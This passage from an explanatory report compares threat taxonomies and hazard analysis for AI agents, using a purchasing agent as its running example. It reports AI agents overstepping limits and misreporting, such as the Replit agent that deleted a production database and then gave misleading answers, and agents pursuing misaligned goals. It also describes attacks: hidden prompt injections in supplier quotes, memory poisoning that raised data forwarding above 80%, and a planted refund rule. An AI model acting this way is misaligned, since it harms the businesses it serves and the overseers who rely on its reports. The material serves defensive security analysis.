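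Other publishers have repeated both versions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* uses "compromised or misaligned", while *Rogue agents*, a training course from the security vendor Snyk, uses "malicious or compromised". Two companies could each follow a reputable summary of ASI10 and disagree about whether it covers the overbuying AI agent.

One way to reconcile the versions is to define "rogue" by conduct and leave the cause open. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, another vendor's explanation, does this by applying ASI10 once the AI agent's behaviour diverges from its purpose. A prompt injection or a tampered component may have started the divergence, but those have their own entries. An AI agent that follows one line of injected white text and then returns to normal work would come under ASI01. If the injected text left it pursuing the outsider's aim for weeks, ASI10 would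 apply as well.

OWASP's definition is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much divergence is enough. A single order for 4,000 filters may be a mistake, while ten oversized orders with misleading reasons are a pattern. Snyk notes that a rogue AI agent's actions can each look reasonable and become harmful only in combination, so rules that check one action at a time will miss them, as they would the eight orders of 500 filters that were each within the limit. A company that wants to use the category therefore needs to set its own threshold, such as a total quantity per month.

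The Replit incident is also a less certain example than its place on the list suggests. In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a production database belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin. In Sotiropoulos's account, it invented a maintenance task, ran the command and then produced misleading answers about what it had done. Either misaligned conduct or a series of errors followed by plausible-sounding text would explain this. As with the PocketOS "confession", the agent's own answers are not enough to establish which occurred.

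In the same month, OWASP classified two of its best-known incidents, Replit and Amazon Q, in two different ways each. Its longer guide puts the Replit incident under T17, supply chain compromise, and blames poor separation between test and production systems, tools without a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts. T17 describes tampered components from a supplier, and none of these causes is one. The Amazon Q incident fits T17 well, but the launch announcement for the Top 10 lists it under tool misuse.

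The label affects how the company responds. OWASP recommends isolating rogue AI agents, revoking their privileges and watching for attempts to return under another identity. These measures suit an impostor that an outsider has introduced. But if the purchasing AI agent overbuys because of its model, the problem can return when the company suspends it and starts a fresh copy.

### MAESTRO: seven layers

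The OWASP lists start from possible threats, while MAESTRO, which Ken Huang proposed in 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, starts from the parts of the system where threats could occur. A team using MAESTRO divides the system into seven layers and looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross between layers, before rating the risks and choosing controls.

OWASP describes MAESTRO as an extension of STRIDE, an older method with six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the purchasing AI agent, the layers might look like this:

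| MAESTRO layer | In the purchasing system |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | The rented language model |
| 2. Data operations | Memory, quotes and the vendor database |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The harness that builds the context and runs the tools |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | The servers and networks the harness runs on |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and alarms |
| 6. Security and compliance | Permissions, approval limits and purchasing rules |
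| 7. Agent ecosystem | Suppliers, buyers and any other AI agents it deals with |

The layers make it harder to forget a component. At Layer 5, for instance, the team considers how somebody could attack the logs. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of a playbook that applies the method, describes how an attacker could hide an important entry without deleting it, by flooding the logs with others that look legitimate.

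The playbook combines OWASP's original fifteen threats with an extended catalogue and twelve threats it lists as missing from both. In one of these, a supplier changes a tool's description after the company has approved the tool, which also changes the AI agent's context. In another, the system checks a permission but acts on it later, when the permission may have changed. This could happen with a purchase order that waits overnight for a delivery date.

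Eleven of the twelve additions belong to more than one layer, and seven of them involve the agent framework. The layers therefore work well as a list of places to look for threats, but not as exclusive categories. For example, an attack that fills the context with hostile text belongs to layer 1 because the model gives less weight to its instructions, and to layer 3 because the harness let the text in. A team that assigned the attack to only one layer might fix only one of these weaknesses.

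The playbook numbers the threats in its extended catalogue T16 to T47 and warns readers that these numbers are its own. OWASP has since assigned T16 and T17 to other threats, so a reference to "T17" is ambiguous unless it names the list.

MAESTRO covers harm without an attacker mostly under T7, which it describes more broadly than OWASP does. The playbook defines T7 as an AI agent deviating from intended behaviour or policies, and its warning signs include "non-determinism", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. T7 can therefore include the misread quote, which OWASP's table excludes as random error. The cross-layer threats in Huang's original version also include misaligned goals that spread from one AI agent to others.

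Knowing the layer doesn't show whether the cause was an attack or a mistake, though. The outsider's white line and the honest misreading both pass through layers 1, 2 and 3 and produce the same order. The company can use MAESTRO to identify which components to examine, but it needs another way to record why the order went out.

### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's AI red team, which tests the company's own products, published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems in April 2025. The team started with failures it had seen in its own tests, reviewed the list with other groups at Microsoft, and interviewed practitioners outside the company. Each entry describes a way the system can go wrong, so it doesn't have to involve an attacker.

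Microsoft classifies failures in AI agents as either security or safety failures, and as either novel or existing. Security failures damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society. Novel failures occur only in systems built from AI agents. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems but are more likely or more serious in AI agents.

| | Security | Safety |
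|---|---|---|
| Novel | Somebody adds a malicious AI agent to a group; somebody redirects the flow of work between AI agents | An organisation loses knowledge by delegating too much; an AI agent puts its task ahead of users' safety |
| Existing | Prompt injection; memory poisoning; incorrect permissions | Hallucination; misinterpreted instructions; biased output |

The purchasing AI agent's honest mistakes are easy to place here. A misread quote is a hallucination or a misinterpretation, both of which are existing safety failures. Overbuying is harder to place. The nearest entry describes an AI agent that puts its task ahead of users' safety, but buying too many air filters doesn't endanger anyone. Excessive agency, an existing security failure in which an AI agent has too much freedom to act, covers the condition that let the agent overbuy but not the goal behind the orders.

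A single incident can fall on both sides of the division between security and safety. If the AI agent misinterprets a request and emails a confidential price to the wrong supplier, the loss of confidentiality is a security failure, but its cause, misinterpretation, is on the safety side. A company with separate security and safety teams would have to decide which of them investigates.

#### The memory-poisoning case study

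The red team tested one of its entries on an AI email assistant that could save and retrieve notes. Without breaking into the mailbox, the attacker sent an email telling the assistant to remember to forward messages on a certain subject to the attacker's address. When a genuine message on that subject arrived, the assistant could find this instruction in its memory and follow it.

The attack succeeded in 40% of attempts. One obstacle was that the assistant didn't always check its memory before dealing with a message. After the testers changed its instructions to encourage this check, the success rate rose above 80%.

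The increase is more informative than either figure because it came from a change that most companies would welcome. A purchasing department, for example, wants its AI agent to remember that a supplier delivers only on Thursdays and would probably write the same instruction. If the agent saves notes from suppliers' emails to memory, making that memory more reliable also makes a planted note more dangerous. The two percentages describe one assistant with one set of instructions, so they aren't estimates for the purchasing agent.

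Microsoft classifies memory poisoning as an existing failure because other AI systems also store information that an attacker could corrupt. The case study shows that this label is a poor guide to urgency. A team that dealt with novel failures first, assuming it already understood the existing ones, would have left this attack for later.

### The joint government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote guidance on AI agents with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They address governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies. They sort risks into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario:

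| Group | What it covers | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access and stolen identities | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement AI agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permissions and weak separation | A compromised scheduling component gives an attacker a route into billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | Misaligned goals, deception, unpredictability and manipulation | An insider asks an AI agent to install a patch and delete the firewall logs |
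| Structural | Failures that arise from connections between components | AI agents keep handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions, inaccurate output and poor visibility | Several AI agents approve a payment and nobody can tell which one made the error |

The procurement scenario resembles the one with the purchasing AI agent, but the organisation is more careless. It gives its AI agent access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. After an attacker takes over a minor tool, the audit logs look legitimate because every action comes from a trusted identity. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

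The groups are based on which of the organisation's choices create a risk, so they are easy to assign to people. An identity team can handle privilege risks, and the system's designers can handle configuration risks. The agencies give similar advice for developers, vendors and operators at each stage of the system's life.

The agencies cover harm without an attacker in several places. The overbuying AI agent is a behaviour risk, under "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". The agencies' example there is an AI agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. An AI agent that misunderstands an ambiguous request belongs under the same heading. The misread quote probably belongs under accountability, where the agencies discuss inaccurate model output.

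Their scenario for behaviour risks is also an odd choice. The AI agent deletes the firewall logs at a malicious insider's request, and it can do so only because the organisation gave it write access across the file system, so the scenario would fit equally well under privilege. The agencies put rogue AI agents under structural risks and attribute them to compromise, such as tampering, stolen credentials or poisoned data. A misaligned AI agent that nobody has attacked may therefore count as rogue in OWASP's Top 10 but not in the five governments' guidance.

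### Extending existing risk management

The agencies say organisations should handle AI agents within their established cyber security frameworks. They reason that an AI agent is an IT system running on ordinary hardware and networks, and that familiar principles such as least privilege, layered defences and incident response still apply. They recommend OWASP's lists and MITRE's ATLAS for identifying threats within this existing risk management.

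The agencies are still cautious about adopting AI agents widely. They acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for AI agents, and they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether something simpler would do. The purchasing AI agent, which spends money and reads confidential prices, may already go beyond those limits. The agencies recommend that a human approve actions that are hard to reverse, and that the system's designers, not the AI agent, decide where approval is required.

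Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has also chosen to extend its existing guidance. In October 2025 it opened a consultation on a draft addendum on securing agentic AI, which accompanies the AI security guidelines it published a year earlier. Under the draft, system owners map the AI agent's workflow, identify risks along it and choose controls for each stage of the system's life. Because risks are tied to points in the workflow, an owner can mark the step where the purchasing AI agent reads a quantity from a quote as a risk, whether or not anyone tampers with the quote.

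The clearest treatment of harm without an attacker is in a request for information on securing AI agents, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in January 2026. The request describes three sources of risk: hostile data that a model reads, insecure models such as those trained on poisoned data, and models that take harmful actions without any hostile input, for example because their goals are misaligned. Under NIST's older guide to risk assessment, misalignment would have to be classed as a structural threat, the same type as a worn-out disk.

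The January request is only a set of questions with a short introduction. NIST hasn't defined the three sources precisely enough for an analyst to classify incidents with them, and the misread quote would still fall into the same category as misalignment. IT Brew reports that another part of NIST published a concept paper in February on governing AI agents, including standards for their identity and authorisation. David Soto, security chief at Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". He too wants to adapt existing rules to AI agents.

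Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, argue that most current controls assume AI systems that are short-lived, narrow in scope or under close human supervision. AI agents keep memories, work with one another and act with less oversight. The observation is fair, but it supports adding entries to threat lists and tightening controls more than it supports a separate system of risk management. The purchasing company already has procedures for approving suppliers, limiting accounts and recalling payments, and would still need all of them under any new framework.

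### One data leak under three schemes

One afternoon, an outsider caused the vendor list to leak by hiding a line in a quote. This single leak shows how the threat lists work when a company uses them to record an incident.

| What the label describes | OWASP | MAESTRO | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | T6 goal manipulation | T6, borrowed from OWASP | Prompt injection |
| Component | T2 tool misuse, for the email tool | Layers 1, 2, 3 and 6 | None needed |
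| Weakness | T3 privilege compromise, if the account had access it didn't need | T3, at layer 6 | Incorrect permissions |
| Consequence | Sensitive information disclosure, in OWASP's list for language model applications | Data leakage | A security failure |

All of these labels are correct, because the outsider changed the AI agent's goal, the agent misused a legitimate tool, and its account could read more than the agent needed. An analyst who had to choose one entry from OWASP's list would record only part of the event.

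OWASP's examples have the same overlap. For an AI assistant connected to a user's email and files, OWASP illustrates both T2 and T6 with an injection that makes the assistant search for sensitive data and leak it. The only difference is that the T2 attack sends the data in a calendar invitation and the T6 attack puts it in a link. Under T1, OWASP describes a third leak, in which the injected text stays in the assistant's memory and makes it send data out whenever the user returns.

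The labels change again if there is no attacker. Suppose the AI agent instead tells a losing supplier what its competitor charged, simply because the supplier asked. OWASP's T2 and T6 both refer to attackers, so the nearest entry is T7, provided the analyst uses the definition in OWASP's table and counts a badly judged email as a misinterpreted goal. In Microsoft's scheme, the cause becomes misinterpreted instructions, which falls under safety, although the result is still a loss of confidentiality. The MAESTRO layers involved hardly change, because the information took much the same path.

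When a leak fits two labels, the statistics depend on who records it. Suppose a company has twelve leaks in a year, all involving both an injection and the email tool. One analyst records five of them as T6 (goal manipulation), another records four as T2 (tool misuse), and a third records the remaining three as both. The company's chart then shows eight cases of goal manipulation and seven of tool misuse, a total of fifteen for twelve leaks. If the second analyst leaves and her replacement prefers T6, tool misuse will appear to fall sharply the following year even though security hasn't changed.

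One defence of the OWASP and MAESTRO lists is that they are meant for planning, where overlap is useful. A team that doesn't think of prompt injection when it reads T6 may think of it at T2, when it considers what the email tool could send. Each label also suggests a different fix: screening the quote, restricting the recipients or narrowing the account's access. Any of the three might have prevented the leak, but a list with only one entry for the leak might have led the company to only one fix.

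That defence holds for planning. For incident records, the company can keep the same labels if the analyst writes down what each one refers to and the company counts leaks by incident number rather than by label. Entering "T6 as cause, T2 as tool, T3 as weakness" takes a few seconds longer than entering "T6", but it lets the company see at the end of the year that all twelve leaks went out by email.

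## Research taxonomies with several axes

An incident record that lists "T6 as cause, T2 as tool, T3 as weakness" classifies one leak in three ways. Some researchers build their taxonomies this way from the start, making each question about a threat an axis and giving every threat a value on each axis.

Suppose a company wants to distinguish five ways into an AI agent and seven kinds of harm. A single list of every combination would need 35 entries, while two axes need only twelve values in total. Axes also make gaps visible, because a combination nobody has studied shows up as an empty cell, though some empty cells may represent combinations that can't occur.

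The simplest multi-axis taxonomy adds a second label to an older scheme. STRIDE sorts threats into six kinds by the security property they defeat. Spoofing, for example, defeats authentication, and tampering defeats integrity. A team goes through its system part by part and asks which of the six could occur there. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) extends STRIDE with a framework called ATFAA, which gives each of nine threats a STRIDE label and one of five domains specific to AI agents, such as reasoning or persistence over time. A false note in the purchasing AI agent's memory would be tampering under STRIDE, and the second label would show that the damage may come much later. The framework rests mainly on literature and theory. Seven practitioners reviewed it, but Narajala and Narayan leave tests against live systems to later work.

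### Layers and time

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a list of attack types doesn't show where to put a control. In one incident, a malicious email connector secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. In another, text hidden in project files could make GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, run commands. Chu finds that both fall under "insecure plugin design" in OWASP's list for language model applications. But the first calls for checking a component before the agent loads it, and the second for isolating what the agent does after it reads a file.

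Chu's alternative, the Layered Attack Surface Model, has seven layers, much like MAESTRO, and adds a time axis for the delay between planting an attack and its effect. In the first three of the axis's four classes, the attack takes effect within the same call to the model, later in the same session, or in another session through the memory. The fourth class covers attacks not contained in any session, where either the AI agent's behaviour drifts gradually or a trigger activates something dormant in the model's weights.

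In one of Chu's examples, a customer complains to a support AI agent about a missing refund and attaches a PDF. The PDF contains microscopic text instructing the AI agent to remember that this customer's refunds above $500 need no check. Six weeks later, the AI agent finds the note in its memory and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The term "prompt injection" is accurate for the PDF, but it also covers attacks that take effect in seconds. The delay matters because it gives the company time to find and delete the note.

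Chu placed 116 papers, published between January 2021 and April 2026, on the grid. Some belong in several cells, so there are 144 assignments:

| Layer | Same call | Same session | Later session | Drift or dormant trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation (the model) | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 2. Cognitive (reasoning and planning) | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4. Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
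| 5. Coordination between AI agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6. Ecosystem (components from outside) | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Governance (logs and accountability) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

#### The least-studied corner

The six cells that combine the bottom three layers with the two slowest classes contain 9 of the 144 assignments, or 6.3%. An even spread across all 28 cells would have put about 31 there.

This corner has few assignments because researchers write little about the bottom three layers and little about slow attacks, not because they unusually neglect the combination. Of the 144 assignments, 38 are in those layers and 39 are in the two slow classes. If layer and speed were unrelated, the corner would contain about ten (38 × 39 ÷ 144).

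Chu adds that this corner contains the most severe threats, so effort is inversely related to severity. The survey has no severity scale, so this is a judgement rather than a measured correlation. Chu's three examples don't support it well either. Only misalignment is clearly in the corner. Corrupted long-term memory belongs to layer 3, and the survey's list of research gaps puts covert collusion between AI agents in the two fast classes.

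Chu coded all the papers alone, and nobody measured whether a second person would have put them in the same cells. Chu published the coding and tested the 6.3% share by dropping papers and moving assignments at random, and it stayed between 4.8% and 8.3%. These tests account for random errors but not for systematic bias, which one of the coding rules introduces. The rule assigns doubtful papers to the lower-numbered layer and the faster class, away from the corner. Recoding the eight most doubtful papers changed the corner's count by at most two, so the rule probably exaggerates the gap only slightly.

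#### Principal trust inversion

For attacks at the tool layer, Chu proposes a single cause. An AI agent should rank the sources of its instructions, with the developer first, then the company that operates it, then the user, and the environment last. "Principal trust inversion" occurs when text from the environment gets the weight of text from higher up, because the result of a tool call enters the context with no mark of how far to trust it. The white line in the supplier's quote is a case of this. (Chu counts the environment as the lowest principal, a wider use of the word than in the rest of this account, where a supplier isn't a principal at all.)

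Chu concludes that a defence has to label tool results with a level of trust. To the model, a label is more text in the context, so it helps only if something enforces it. The harness could do this by refusing large orders whenever the context contains a supplier's email.

Chu attributes every documented attack at this layer to trust inversion in one place, and nearly every attack in another. The weaker claim is safer, because the layer also includes AI agents that break into other people's software on instruction. In one study that Chu cites, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of published flaws, and the attack did not require the agent to trust a tool result too much.

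#### Can a control at one layer detect an attack at another?

Chu says it can't, and offers a proof. Suppose a filter reads only incoming emails, and an attacker has altered only the AI agent's memory. The emails are the same as before, so the filter's output is too. If it flags 2% of emails on an ordinary day, it flags 2% after the attack, and its alarms carry no information about the memory. In general:

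P(alarm, given the attack) = P(alarm, given no attack)

The proof is valid, but it follows almost immediately from its assumptions. It assumes that the control reads data from only one layer, that the attack leaves that layer's data unchanged, and that the layers' data do not overlap. All three assumptions often fail in a working AI agent.

The layers' data overlap because instructions, notes and suppliers' emails reach the model as one sequence of text. Chu describes layer 1's data as the trained weights in one passage, but in another includes the tokens, or pieces of text, that a filter reads. If tokens count, every supplier's email belongs to layer 1 as well as layer 4.

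Chu considers it normal for a control to read a single layer, but the survey assigns five of the 15 kinds of defence it lists, including human review and sandboxing, to two layers each.

The condition on attacks is the hardest to meet, because an attack that stays in one layer usually does little damage. The refund attack, for example, arrives in a PDF, passes through the memory and ends in a payment. Chu acknowledges that dangerous attacks often cross layers, and the formal statement excludes attacks whose payload spans more than one. If a note planted in the memory makes the purchasing AI agent request 4,000 filters, the attack has changed the order, so a limit of 500 in the ordering system can stop it without detecting the note.

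A control can't detect an attack until the attack reaches data that the control reads. In the refund case, a check on new notes could have stopped the attack six weeks before an alarm on large payments could have stopped the payment.

#### Harm without an adversary

Chu also argues that lists of attack types misclassify harm that has no external adversary. If training has given a model the wrong goal, there is no attack to classify. Chu calls this case the "agentic insider threat" and puts it in the governance layer, where monitoring over many sessions might reveal it.

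The criticism applies to MITRE's ATLAS, which catalogues what adversaries do. It applies less to OWASP's lists for AI agents, which include entries for misaligned behaviour. Chu's comparison uses OWASP's list for language model applications, not its lists for agents.

Chu's category has problems too. It includes dormant triggers in a model's weights, which somebody may well have planted by tampering with the training, in which case there is an adversary after all. Chu also states that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, because by definition such an AI agent behaves correctly in tests. This definition excludes a misaligned AI agent that misbehaves in tests. If the company caught the overbuying AI agent by varying the delivery time in a trial, it would no longer fit the category, although its goal would be just as wrong.

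The misread quote does not fit naturally into any cell, because the time axis measures either the delay between planting something and its effect or a gradual drift, and a single honest misreading involves neither.

### Surface, boundary, property and architecture

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, use four axes. They reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and sorted the threats into 32 families, each with one or more values on every axis:

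- The surface is the part of the system that the threat affects, such as the goal, the memory or the tools.
- The boundary is where hostile information or authority crosses between parties, for instance between an AI agent and a person, a tool or another AI agent.
- The property is what the threat violates, such as confidentiality or the integrity of the goal.
- The architecture is the arrangement in which researchers have tested the threat, from a single AI agent to a network whose connections change.

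Three experiments show what the extra axes add. AgentDojo hides instructions in the results of tool calls, while AiTM inserts them into messages between AI agents. Both affect the AI agents' reasoning, so a taxonomy that recorded only surfaces would group them together, even though they act through different boundaries. MAMA measures how much personal data leaks from one AI agent to another. It shares a boundary with AiTM, and a taxonomy that recorded only boundaries would miss that MAMA concerns confidentiality whereas AiTM redirects what the AI agents do.

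Vulnerability also depends on how the AI agents are connected. Chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next, were especially vulnerable to AiTM, but in MAMA they were generally among the arrangements that leaked less. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies differ in what the attacker controls and in how the agents communicate. A company therefore needs to specify the attack before calling any arrangement the safest.

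The architecture axis describes the evidence, whereas the other three describe the threat. A missing value on this axis means that none of the reviewed studies tested that arrangement, so the threat may still occur there. Baek and colleagues looked more closely at 22 studies that had carried out attacks and released code, prompts, data or test scripts. Sixteen tested single AI agents and six tested groups. Studies without public materials were excluded, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. Chu's count also suggests that groups receive less attention, with 15 of 144 assignments at the coordination layer, though the two surveys draw partly on the same papers.

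#### Labels without an order

The scheme records neither the order of events nor what caused what, as Baek and colleagues say themselves. For incident records, this is its main limitation. Consider two invented cases:

1. An outsider's email makes the purchasing AI agent save a false note. A month later, the note makes it send out vendor records.
2. The AI agent answers a supplier's question by sending out vendor records. An outsider who has access to the supplier's mailbox uses them to write a convincing email, which makes the AI agent save a false note.

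Both cases receive the same labels because both affect memory and reasoning, cross the boundary between the AI agent and its environment, and violate confidentiality and the integrity of stored knowledge. Checking new notes would have prevented the leak in the first case. In the second, the records had been sent out before there was any note to check, so preventing the leak required a restriction on outgoing mail. An analyst can record this difference by labelling each step separately, in order.

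The taxonomy also limits which harms count. Baek and colleagues include misalignment only if an adversary induced it, somebody implanted it, or it is exploitable as a security failure. The overbuying AI agent qualifies if a supplier could exploit it, for example by sending warnings about shortages to get larger orders. Otherwise it is excluded, even if it costs the company just as much. This limit is reasonable for a survey of security research, but a company that used the taxonomy for its incident records would need another place to record the excluded losses.

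### AgentCanary: entry and impact

Li and colleagues use axes to design tests rather than to sort papers. AgentCanary, their security test from June 2026, has one axis for how an attack enters and another for its impact. They object to lists that put "indirect injection" beside "system damage", because such lists mix entry routes with results.

There are five entries and seven impacts. The impacts are damage to the local system, loss of data, contamination of memory or skills, misuse of privileges, network attacks, business abuse and financial harm. Each of the 496 basic tasks pairs one entry with one impact:

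| Entry | Tasks | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 46 | The user asks for something harmful, openly or under a pretext |
| External content | 181 | The request is harmless, but an email, web page or other source contains hidden instructions |
| Skills and tools | 110 | The AI agent has an add-on taken from public collections of real malicious skills |
| Memory | 104 | The memory contains a harmful rule that an innocent-sounding phrase will trigger |
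| Intrinsic failure | 55 | The request is ordinary but ambiguous, urgent or hard to undo, and there is no attacker |

In the memory tasks, the trigger can be a phrase such as "according to my standard performance testing procedure". The user's request looks normal, so the AI agent can avoid harm only by questioning its own stored rule. Some of the tasks with external content present the hidden instruction as a step the AI agent must complete before it can do what the user asked.

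The AI agents work in a sandbox with real tools, and with inboxes, web pages and virtual bank accounts prepared for each task. Li and colleagues score the full record of each task on whether harm occurred, whether the AI agent recognised the danger, and whether it completed the legitimate task. A single success rate would mix these up. For example, if the purchasing AI agent fails to open a quote that contains a hidden instruction, it does no harm, but it also hasn't recognised the danger or ordered any filters.

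Li and colleagues tested twelve models and three frameworks (the software that runs an AI agent). Risk differed sharply from one entry to another. Agents that avoided harm had often failed to recognise the attack. A company should be cautious about that kind of safety, because an agent that avoided harm by chance may not do so when the attacker changes the wording.

#### Why one phenomenon is on both axes

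Poisoned skills and contaminated memory are on both axes because a test can start before or after the contamination. Starting afterwards lets researchers study the second half of an attack without waiting for the first half to succeed, but the resulting success rate covers only the second half. Suppose one hostile email in five gets a false note into the memory, and a saved note leads to a bad order half the time. A test that starts with the note in place will give a success rate of 50%, while only 10% of the emails end in a bad order.

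AgentCanary's memory tasks partly fill a gap that Chu identified. None of the ten benchmarks in Chu's survey tested attacks that are planted in one session and take effect in a later one. Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting and effect. AgentCanary tests the later part of such an attack, when the AI agent already has the planted rule in its memory.

Li and colleagues credit the older Agent Security Bench with covering contaminated memory, while Chu classes it as testing only fast attacks. Both can be right if the contamination takes effect within the same session. The disagreement shows how much the count in any one cell depends on the coder's definitions.

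### Who caused the harm

None of these schemes has an axis for the party that caused the harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository does. It is a database, launched in 2024 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of risks taken from published frameworks. It codes the cause of each risk on three axes:

- Entity: a human, an AI system, or other.
- Intent: intentional if the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is unexpected, or other.
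- Timing: before deployment, after deployment, or other.

This definition of intent doesn't require a human mind, so an AI system can cause harm intentionally, which NIST's guide doesn't allow for. The four possible origins of the order for 4,000 filters would fit the schemes roughly as follows:

| Origin of the order | Chu | Baek and colleagues | Li and colleagues | MIT entity and intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
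| Outsider's hidden text | Tool layer, same call | Boundary with the environment | External content | Human, intentional |
| Dishonest buyer's request | Tool layer, same call | Boundary with people | The user | Human, intentional |
| AI agent's misreading | No clear place | Outside the scope | Intrinsic failure | AI, unintentional |
| AI agent's goal of avoiding shortages | Governance layer, slowest class | Only if somebody could exploit it | Intrinsic failure | AI, intentional |

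The first two rows differ in the middle columns but match in the last, because an outsider and an employee are both humans acting on purpose. The company therefore can't use the MIT axes to decide whether to secure a mailbox or dismiss a buyer. The bottom two rows show the opposite pattern, since AgentCanary puts a mistake and a wrong goal under the same entry, while the MIT axes separate them.

The MIT coding also records one entity per risk. An analyst who enters "human" for the outsider's hidden text leaves out the AI agent that placed the order, while entering "AI" leaves out the outsider. Coding each step separately solves this, as it did for the missing sequence of events.

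Timing causes a similar difficulty. The overbuying AI agent acquired its goal in training, before the company deployed it, but placed every bad order afterwards. The MIT axis allows only one value here, so the analyst has to choose between the origin and the effect. Chu's time axis records the delay between them, which is more useful for deciding how far back in the logs to look.

Intent is the hardest entry to fill in. An analyst who writes "AI, intentional" has to know that the AI agent was pursuing a goal, so "other" is the accurate entry until the company has tested for one.

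## Hazard analysis, which needs no attacker

Hazard analysis, a practice from safety engineering, lets a company choose its controls before it has filled in the entry for intent. The analyst starts from the losses the company wants to prevent, works back to the commands that could lead to them, and looks for causes last.

One of the most influential methods is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed from her work on accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Older methods look for a failed part, but in many modern accidents every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in *STPA Handbook* from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The cars moved with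 the ferry while their engines were off, so the device disabled them. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, although no part had failed and nobody was stealing a car.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its information about the current state of the process. If the process model is wrong, it can cause an accident even if all the equipment works. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, for example, registered a false signal from the landing legs as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

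William Young and Leveson extended the method to security as STPA-Sec, which aims to control a system's weaknesses rather than anticipate each attacker. Leveson (2020) similarly holds, in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, that security should cover more than keeping intruders out. In STPA-Sec, the analyst follows the same steps as in the original method and considers adversaries only in the last one.

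### A payment order, step by step

Suppose the company lets the purchasing AI agent pay suppliers as well as order from them. It can send a payment order to the company's payment system and run a standing order for regular bills such as the rent on a storage unit.

The analyst first names the losses, which can involve anything that matters to people with a stake in the system. Two are enough here: the company loses money, or it runs out of supplies because an unpaid supplier stops delivering.

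The next step is to identify the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. The hazards here are a wrong payment (one that the company doesn't owe or that goes to the wrong party) and a valid bill left unpaid past its due date. A wrong payment is not yet a loss, because the bank may still recall it. Leveson and Thomas warn against including a component or a cause in a hazard. "Somebody deceives the AI agent" would be a bad entry, because money can reach the wrong party in other ways.

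The analyst then draws a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback comes back. The finance manager sets payment limits. The buyer gives the AI agent its tasks and confirms deliveries. The AI agent sends payment orders to the payment system, which instructs the bank. Confirmations and lists of payments travel back up. A supplier has no authority over the AI agent, so the supplier's invoice enters the diagram from the side, as information.

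In this diagram, the AI agent sits below the buyer and above the payment system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can be both a controller and a controlled process in the same system. Engineers are used to this, since an aircraft's automation also takes commands from the crew and gives commands to the brakes.

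With the diagram complete, the analyst goes through each command and lists the unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is a command that, in a particular context, leads to a hazard. Withholding a command can also be unsafe, so there are four kinds:

| Kind | Example for the purchasing AI agent | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It sends no payment order for a correct invoice that is due today | Unpaid bill |
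| Given when harmful | It sends a payment order to an account that does not belong to the supplier | Wrong payment |
| Wrongly timed or ordered | It sends the payment order before the buyer has confirmed that the filters arrived | Wrong payment, if they never arrive |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It ends the standing order for the storage unit before the lease ends, or keeps it running afterwards | Unpaid bill, or wrong payment |

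The last row applies only to commands that have a duration, so it uses the standing order. A single payment order is over as soon as the AI agent sends it. An incorrect amount, such as 34,000 euros on an invoice for 3,400, belongs in the second row.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds are provably complete as categories, but an analyst can still fail to think of a context. For example, an analyst who has never heard of suppliers changing banks may leave the wrong account out of the table.

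Finally, the analyst turns each entry into a constraint. The entry about the wrong account, for example, becomes a rule that the AI agent must not send a payment order to an account that isn't the supplier's.

### The attacker appears in the last step

None of the four rows gives a reason for the AI agent's behaviour. Leveson and Thomas require the context of an unsafe control action to be the actual situation, such as whose account it is, not the controller's mistaken information about it. "Pays the wrong account because of a forged invoice" would combine the unsafe action with one of its possible causes.

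The causes belong in the loss scenarios, which make up the last step. The analyst takes one unsafe control action and looks around the control loop for everything that could explain it. For the payment to the wrong account, the four origins of the bad filter order reappear, each at a different point:

| Explanation of the wrong payment | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|
| An outsider hides a line in an invoice stating that the supplier has changed banks | False information reaches the AI agent |
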